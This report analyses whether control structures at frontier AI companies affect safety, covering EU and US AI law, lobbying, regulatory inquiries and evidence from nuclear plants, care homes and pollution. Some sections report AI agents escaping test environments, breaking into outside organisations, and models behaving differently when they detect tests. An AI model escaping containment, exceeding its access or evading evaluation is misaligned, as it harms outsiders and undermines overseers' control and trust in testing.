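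- mission-bound: 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2
- founder-controlled: 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.3

This is a gap of 0.9 points, close to the real gap of 1.1, even though the structures have no effect in this example.

Anthropic probably resembles this example. Its founders set up the Trust because they were already worried about AI, and the same worry could explain its safety research and relative openness. The timing supports this reading, since Anthropic had already scored 2.64 and 2.67 in the two 2025 editions, before the Trust's directors gained their board majority in April 2026. It scored 2.66 in the first edition after the change, though that edition's evidence covered only seven weeks of the new majority. The Trust's majority therefore cannot explain Anthropic's lead, unless managers were already acting in anticipation of it.

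OpenAI's score rose by 0.21 between the two 2025 editions, and much of the rise came from a better governance grade. The company completed its restructuring between the editions, and the panel was at least partly grading the new structure itself, since one reviewer thought the settlement was "not optimal" but "far better than expected". The structure had almost no time to affect how OpenAI tested its models, because the institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition eleven days after the restructuring.

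By contrast, founders controlled Meta and xAI throughout. From December to July, Meta's score rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52. Those changes must have come from something other than a change in control, such as new managers, new policies or a decision about whether to answer a survey. By July the gap between the two companies was 0.67 points, more than the 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Better evidence would come from a company that changed either its structure or its leaders, but not both. Anthropic's listing changed its structure by giving its founders more votes, while its leaders stayed. If its safety practices weaken over the next few editions of the ratings and its competitors' do not, that would be some evidence that the structure mattered.

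## What AI law requires and what it leaves to the company

As of December 2026, the AI laws in force in the European Union and the United States mostly require companies to write their own safety rules and follow them. No law in either place sets how much risk a company may take when it releases a frontier model, so whoever controls the company still makes the most important choices.

### The laws in force and the bills in Congress

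| Rule | Status | Top penalty | Who sets the safety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company, but the European Commission can challenge it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The company, though a state office can write further rules |
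| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill, not yet law | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | The federal government, in general terms |

The EU's AI law is the strictest in force. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Based on annualised revenues in autumn 2026, the largest fine would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2 billion for Anthropic.

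The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, a company defines its own risk levels, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and reports to the AI Office on each new model. Officials can dispute that explanation.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds they use to identify a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company breaks the law if it violates its own framework, but the state cannot reject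 a framework for being too permissive.

An earlier, tougher version of the law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules. This may be the bigger difference, since New York could tighten some requirements without passing another law.

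The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which two House committees received on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Sources told Gold that only a Senate bill still in preparation had a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

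The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for such risks.

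### One release under current law

The earlier example of a model worth $10 billion, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, shows how much these laws leave the company to decide. Suppose the model's developer is subject to California's law and plans to sell it in Europe.

| Step | What the law settles | What stays with whoever controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company must notify the Commission once the model meets the EU's computing threshold | Whether to train it |
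| Use inside the company | Its framework must cover the risk, and California gets a confidential summary, normally every three months | Whether to use it, for what and with which safeguards |
| Testing | The EU requires up-to-date methods, and California requires published thresholds | Where to set the thresholds |
| Outside evaluation | California requires the company to disclose how far it involved outsiders | Whom to hire and, in California, whether to hire anyone |
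| Approval | The company must follow its own framework | Who decides, and what they decide |
| Publication | A summary of the risk assessment must appear by the day of release | How much detail to give |
| After release | The company must report serious incidents, and the EU can order a withdrawal | Whether to withdraw the model before anyone orders it |

The law has replaced the founder's discretion most clearly over publication. xAI published its safety findings on Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model, a delay that would now break California law. Meta's short model card for Muse Spark Open would probably satisfy that law, even though the full report came later.

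The largest gap in the law is a company's internal use of its models. An unreleased model can write the code for its successor or escape its test environment. California's emergency services office receives a summary of the risks, but it cannot forbid the internal use, and the summary is exempt from public records requests. The law does not require the company to show the summary to its own directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask for it, as could SpaceX's directors, though Musk can remove any SpaceX director.

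California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A company must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so this law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, unless the models deceived the company's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report any loss of control.

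The financial penalties are too small to outweigh what the company expects to gain from the release. Ten violations in California would cost at most $10 million, a thousandth of that gain. Someone who defied a federal emergency order under the FRONTIER Act for 90 days would pay up to $900 million for one violation, less than a tenth of the gain. That bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry a chief executive more than the fines.

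### Can the law make corporate form irrelevant?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, came to believe that no corporate structure would be enough. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (*The Economist*, 2024), they drew on their time on the board to argue that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should write effective rules independently of the leading AI companies.

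If the law settled every step in the table, it would hardly matter whether a founder or a trust ran the company. The government's June 2026 order had roughly this effect on Anthropic, which took Fable and Mythos offline regardless of what its founders or trustees thought. A FRONTIER Act emergency order would bind Musk and OpenAI's Foundation equally.

However, emergency orders do not affect most decisions. In the example, the expected harm is $21.5 billion, including the company's own losses, while the company gains $10 billion. The model fails the bill's test, which requires benefits to outweigh risks, unless customers gain at least $11.5 billion beyond what they pay. But a verifier has to refer a model to the Secretary only if the risk is "imminent", and a hidden one-in-a-thousand chance may not qualify. The company might then release the model despite a bad assessment.

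Toner and McCauley's diagnosis fits the crisis of 2023. Their remedy would work best if a public body could block a release in advance, but no such body exists yet. The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI did more than any other legal intervention to restrain a frontier company before a release, and they worked by strengthening a committee inside the company.

### When the company writes the standard

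Laws like California's may make corporate form more important. Suppose a founder who cares only about money writes a framework that allows a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, while a board of cautious trustees allows 1 in 2,000. The state would hold each company to its own figure, so only the founder's company could release the $10 billion model. Real frameworks use descriptions such as "moderate" risk instead of probabilities, which leaves even more to the judgment of whoever applies them.

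Corporate law also affects how directors use that freedom. In July 2026, a Delaware court held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of an ordinary corporation, unlike those of a public benefit corporation, must focus solely on stockholders' wealth. Gadinis (2026) cites the case to explain Anthropic's position. Meta's directors could still defend caution as good for shareholders in the long run, so the difference between the two corporate forms is greatest when a danger falls almost entirely on outsiders.

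The whistleblower rules in SB 53 show how law and company structure can reinforce each other. A large developer must let its safety staff report dangers anonymously and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. At Anthropic, a report would reach four directors whom the founders did not elect, while at Meta it would reach directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

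So far, though, mission-bound companies have not used this freedom to bind themselves much more tightly. When Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance plan in December 2025, it wrote that the law would ensure that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later it openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 allows a company to weaken even its legally required framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for California and the EU that critics considered weaker than its voluntary one.

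Enforcement may discourage companies from making precise promises. A company that commits to a precise limit is easier to sue than one that promises to act "appropriately", so a cautious lawyer will recommend vague wording regardless of who controls the company.

Gadinis argues that monitoring is the weak point. Companies can write sensible rules before the law requires them, and he credits Anthropic with doing so and with explaining decisions such as the restricted release of Mythos. But people who discover a failure often hide it. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, he notes, insiders knew well before outsiders did. Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover all of their uses. In his view, Anthropic's structure can protect the company's promises from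 market pressure, but cannot ensure that it keeps them without a credible evaluator.

Independent evaluation would help at all four companies, but the evaluator's independence depends on who hires it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay a licensed verifier. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects competition between verifiers to improve their methods. But competition could also favour verifiers that ask the fewest questions, and licensing would only partly prevent this. Anthropic's Trust already has to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, which gives the decision to people who would not profit from a lenient review. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has anyone in that position.

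### Who is shaping the law

Corporate form could also influence what companies ask lawmakers for. If mission-bound companies consistently asked for stricter rules, their effect on the law might be more valuable than their effect on their own models.

The four companies' responses to the EU's code of practice only partly fit this idea. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Musk's company therefore accepted the same commitments on catastrophic risk as the two mission-bound companies. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

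State legislation divides the companies differently again. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California safety bill that Musk supported and the governor vetoed. Anthropic gave that bill qualified support after amendments and later backed SB 53. In 2026, Anthropic supported a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that this put it "at odds with other big tech firms". OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

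Campaign money shows a similar split between the two mission-bound companies. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated to Leading the Future as an individual. Meta set up its own political committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

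Anthropic's record is the best evidence that a mission can affect lobbying, but the company's draft of a federal bill complicates that record. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly proposed that governments be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to worldwide revenue (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It also asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026)). In October, Politico published a confidential draft of the bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices.

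Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators.

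Critics concentrated on three features, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared with the FRONTIER Act:

- Evaluators would need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
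- The draft would override state safety laws and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, yet Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe.

Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the court procedure to the way the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objected that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to remove a model first and argue afterwards.

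Both have a point. Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, because a court had found that the government illegally retaliated against it that year. But the FRONTIER Act would allow a court to review a temporary suspension within weeks, so a dangerous model would not have to stay in use while the government proved its case.

In December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The Trust is not publicly known to have reviewed it either. If the Trust did not, the people who are supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission had no part in a proposal that could have set the rules for the whole industry.

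On this evidence, a company's corporate form is a poor predictor of its lobbying. Anthropic usually asks for more regulation than Meta does, but OpenAI has often sided with Google against stricter state bills, and Musk supported a bill that OpenAI opposed. The founders' beliefs and each company's commercial interests explain these positions at least as well as corporate form does. The case that form matters is stronger for the safety standards companies write themselves, because the person in control of the company has a direct legal power to choose them.

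### The first inquiries

Regulators' first major inquiries under these rules concern OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with mission-bound structures. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

In October the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Formal investigations could begin in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission said only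 that it was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, in which agents did damage during testing before release. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that it covered the incidents. But it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment. If that reading is rejected, a company's leaders will keep almost complete discretion in Europe over how they test a model before release.

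The US Federal Trade Commission is using its older power to police unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A company that advertises its caution gives the agency more statements to check, so a founder who promises little about safety is harder to accuse of deception, even if his models are more dangerous.

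The inquiries are evidence against any claim that a mission-bound structure prevents serious failures. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust stopped these escapes, although each company had the authority to require stronger isolation. The inquiries are much weaker evidence that mission-bound companies are less safe than Meta or xAI, which may have disclosed less and, under California's narrow definition, might not have had to report a similar escape.

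## Ownership and safety in other regulated industries

Nuclear plants, care homes and chemical factories have had binding safety rules for decades, and the same rules apply to very different kinds of owners. Profit-seeking owners seem to have run American nuclear plants at least as safely as the regulated utilities they replaced. In care homes, ownership makes a modest difference, usually in favour of nonprofits. The reasons for this contrast help show whether ownership is likely to matter for AI.

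### Nuclear reactors under new owners

Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States to independent power companies. A utility could pass its costs on to customers, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, which removes any trend common to the whole industry. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

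Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a smaller improvement after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The improvement in emergency shutdowns was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The sales may not have made reactors safer, but neither analysis suggests that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

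Hausman attributes the result to the cost of a shutdown. A reactor was so much cheaper to run than a fossil-fuel plant that it earned large profits whenever it was operating, and a safety incident could close it for a long time. This incentive to avoid incidents depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. It may also fail at a plant that is about to close for good, because the owner has few future profits to protect. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with the smaller incidents.

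Scrutiny before a reactor opened may also have improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical controls. But the scrutiny was not necessarily the cause, because a long review might partly reflect a careful applicant.

### Care homes

There is much more evidence on care homes. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) discusses a meta-analysis in which nonprofit homes scored 11% better than for-profit homes on staffing and had 9% fewer pressure ulcers. They also had about 10% fewer faults at government inspections, but that difference could be due to chance. Of the 82 studies reviewed, 40 favoured nonprofits on every statistically significant measure and three favoured for-profits.

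Sicker people may choose one kind of home more often, which would distort these comparisons. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, September 2026), an Australian study, dealt with this by matching residents on age, illnesses, medicines and earlier hospital stays. It drew on data for 205,079 people who entered a home between 2013 and 2018. In cities, residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in their first year than residents of nonprofit homes. The risk was 17% higher in nearby regional areas, and there was no difference in remote areas.

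Matching cannot remove unrecorded differences. The profit motive also cannot explain all of the variation in deaths, since the risk of death in the regional areas was 20% higher in government homes than in nonprofit ones.

In England, one regulator can cancel any care home's right to operate. It forcibly closed 816 homes between 2011 and September 2023, of which 804 were for-profit (Bach-Mortensen, Goodair and Degli Esposti, 2024, *Involuntary closures of for-profit care homes in England*). The closures affected 3.3% of for-profit homes, compared with 0.26% of charitable ones. These figures are not adjusted for how ill the residents were or how much money each home received.

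### Private equity in nursing homes

Profit-seeking owners also differ from one another. Private equity firms typically buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and sell them within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. Their data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people.

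In a simple comparison, deaths during a nursing home stay or within 90 days rose by 2% after a private equity buyout. But the homes also took in healthier patients after buyouts, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to go to a home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, so distance assigns patients to homes somewhat at random. Using this method, they found that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11%.

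The likely reason is staffing. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout, while interest payments rose by more than 200%. Quality fell most at the homes with the most debt.

Private equity firms might choose to buy nursing homes that are already in decline. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of decline before the buyouts, but they acknowledge that their results may not apply to homes such firms would not buy. They also cite studies with conflicting findings. A study of five chains in Ohio used a similar distance method and found little evidence of worse care, though it did not examine deaths. Another study found that buyouts increased nursing hours where homes faced strong competition.

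Newer work mostly supports this concern. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and found that private equity ownership was associated with more rule violations, hospital admissions and deaths, although some care processes improved.

### Hospitals and ambulances

Results for hospitals are more mixed. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Herrera, Rada and colleagues, 2014), an overview of earlier reviews, found higher death rates at for-profit providers than at nonprofit ones but no clear difference between either group and public providers, according to the summary in *Comparing public and private providers*. The University of Oxford's *New study links hospital privatisation to worse patient care* reports that hospitals generally gave worse care after moving from public to private ownership.

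Other studies find no such gap. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports death rates of 6.26% among American heart attack patients in for-profit hospitals and 6.53% among those in nonprofit ones. Patients at nonprofit dialysis clinics had 5% fewer hospital admissions, but the difference disappeared when *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* adjusted for the care patients had received before starting dialysis.

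The best test of why ownership matters comes from Stockholm, where private firms and a public provider run ambulances side by side. Patients can't choose between them, and dispatchers normally send the nearest vehicle. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compares emergencies within areas of about 190 by 140 metres, where it was close to random whether a public or private ambulance came.

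Private ambulance crews set off 8% faster than public crews and reached the patient 7% faster. The county monitored both times and could fine a firm whose crews set off late. But patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, or about 420 extra deaths for each year of service. Private crews left 32% more patients at home and identified fewer heart problems. The firms seem to have saved money by hiring less skilled staff and working them longer. The contracts capped fines at 3% of the contract's value and did not link any fine to patients' health.

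Private owners therefore did better than the public provider on what the county measured, but worse on other outcomes. The comparison doesn't cover nonprofit firms, because none competed for these contracts. Knutsson and Tyrefors also point to a Swedish study in which private care homes had lower death rates than public ones. They suggest that the results may differ because families can reject a bad care home, while ambulance patients have no such choice.

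### Pollution and the limits of liability

Pollution harms people who are not the polluter's customers, as a dangerous AI model would. In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) studied American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After adjusting for industry, location and other characteristics, they found that independent private companies polluted less than listed companies and were less likely to receive penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies with private equity or similar backers did no better than listed ones.

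One explanation is that independent owners are under less pressure for quick profits. The nursing home results also fit this explanation, since private equity firms did worse than other for-profit owners. Both findings mildly support insulating a company's leaders from impatient investors. But companies choose whether to list, and those that stay private may differ in ways the data do not capture. Among listed companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the stock and where boards were larger, which suggests that oversight also helps.

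Liability has a clearer effect. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder in some parts of the country to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed little where courts already protected parents, so Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* compares subsidiaries in the two groups before and after it. Toxic emissions rose by 5–9% where parents gained protection. The subsidiaries there spent less on pollution control, and there was no evidence that they increased production. Subsidiaries with weaker finances accounted for the rise in emissions, which makes sense because they were least able to pay for a clean-up.

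### When ownership still matters

These results suggest that an owner's motives matter most when inspectors cannot see the danger, an accident costs the owner little, and penalties are much smaller than the harm.

| Industry | Can inspectors see the danger? | Cost of a failure to the owner | Penalties compared with the harm | Effect of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Mostly, except the risk of a catastrophe | High, because a closed reactor earns nothing | Strong for ordinary incidents, too low for a catastrophe | Little or none, possibly in favour of profit-seeking owners |
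| Care homes | Partly | Usually low | Severe only in extreme cases | Modest, usually in favour of nonprofits |
| Stockholm ambulances | Response times, but not medical judgment | Low | At most 3% of the contract, and never for deaths | Private firms were faster, but more patients died |
| Chemical plants | Partly | Limited to the subsidiary's assets if the parent is protected | Too low when the subsidiary cannot pay | Not tested directly; emissions rose when parents gained protection |

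The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only a few industries, and no one stated it in advance as a prediction to test. English care homes are a difficult case because for-profit homes were forced to close far more often, even though closure is a severe penalty. Infrequent inspections may explain this. The regulator aims to reinspect homes rated "good" within three and a half years and those rated "outstanding" within five, so an owner can cut costs for a long time before anyone notices.

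### Applying the conditions to frontier AI

AI inspectors can see less than nuclear inspectors can. Much of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from the company's own tests, and *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* shows the problem with relying on self-reported results. In the three years after American home care agencies changed owners, their quality ratings rose by almost half a star. The gains came in measures that the agencies reported themselves, while hospital admissions, which are measured from insurance claims, did not change. The permanent access that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators would be closer to the nuclear model, in which the regulator stations its own inspectors at each plant.

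Like a nuclear reactor, an AI model is very expensive to build and earns money only while it is running. At its autumn 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $180 million in sales each day all its models were offline. A regulator clearly empowered to suspend unsafe models could therefore give even a purely profit-seeking founder a strong reason to prevent visible failures. The EU has this power, but the United States has no general equivalent.

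A shutdown is a much weaker threat against a disaster that would ruin the company anyway. Suppose a precaution prevents a disaster with probability p. The most that a company interested only in money would pay for it is

p × min(H, A)

where H is the total harm and A is everything the company has to lose. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, describe both possibilities for nuclear power. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's owner lost more than the public did, so it had good reason to prevent another accident. Chernobyl showed that the damage outside a plant could be enormous.

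In the earlier example of a $10 billion model, as with Chernobyl, a disaster would do more harm than the operator could pay for. Removing the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is therefore worth $21.5 billion to society but at most $1.5 billion to the company, about 7% as much. Higher fines would not close this gap, because the company could not pay them.

SpaceX may have even less to lose, because it has kept a subsidiary for xAI, which it valued at $250 billion in the acquisition. If a court held only the subsidiary liable, SpaceX would pay at most $250 million for the same precaution. If the whole company were at risk, that limit would be $1.77 billion at the listing valuation. These figures leave out damage to SpaceX's reputation. A parent can also be liable if it runs a dangerous activity itself, which seems quite possible here given how closely Musk manages both companies.

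Penalties in practice are even lower, because current AI fines are small compared with the profit from a major release. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives a similar example from medicine, where drug companies that market opioids aggressively can cause social costs far above any legal liability.

Frontier AI meets all three conditions for the most serious dangers, so who controls a company should still matter. But the effect in other industries is modest enough that we shouldn't expect too much. The 17% gap in the Australian study means that nonprofit homes had about 15% fewer deaths than for-profit ones. If mission-bound control reduced the chance of an AI disaster by as much, the expected harm to outsiders from releasing the $10 billion model would fall from $20 billion to about $17 billion. The release would still be a bad decision, so a mission-bound body would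 help far more by stopping it than by reducing the risk of disaster by 15%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators of nuclear plants and care homes know roughly what a safe plant or home looks like. They can count the same kinds of failure at hundreds of sites over many years, and they can enforce tested standards. AI standards are new, and it is unclear how well today's tests predict the failures of a much more capable model.

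The benefits of nonprofit care also may not carry over to OpenAI and Anthropic, because a charity that owns a care home usually runs it, while the OpenAI Foundation and the Trust only oversee for-profit businesses.

The evidence on founder control is even thinner. Many of the independent private companies that polluted less were probably controlled by a founder or family, but Shive and Forster did not analyze those companies separately. Figures on English care homes from Bach-Mortensen and colleagues point the other way. They imply that, among homes that were still open or had closed without a takeover, the regulator had shut about 10% of those owned by individuals or partnerships, compared with 3% of those owned by companies. Many of these individuals and partnerships probably ran very small businesses with little money to spare, unlike Zuckerberg or Musk.

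*Firm Ownership and Pollution* shows that, in theory, large shareholders want a company to spend less on avoiding pollution than small shareholders do, because they lose more profit for the same environmental benefit. By that reasoning, Musk's 46% stake in SpaceX would make him less willing to pay for public safety than Anthropic's founders are.
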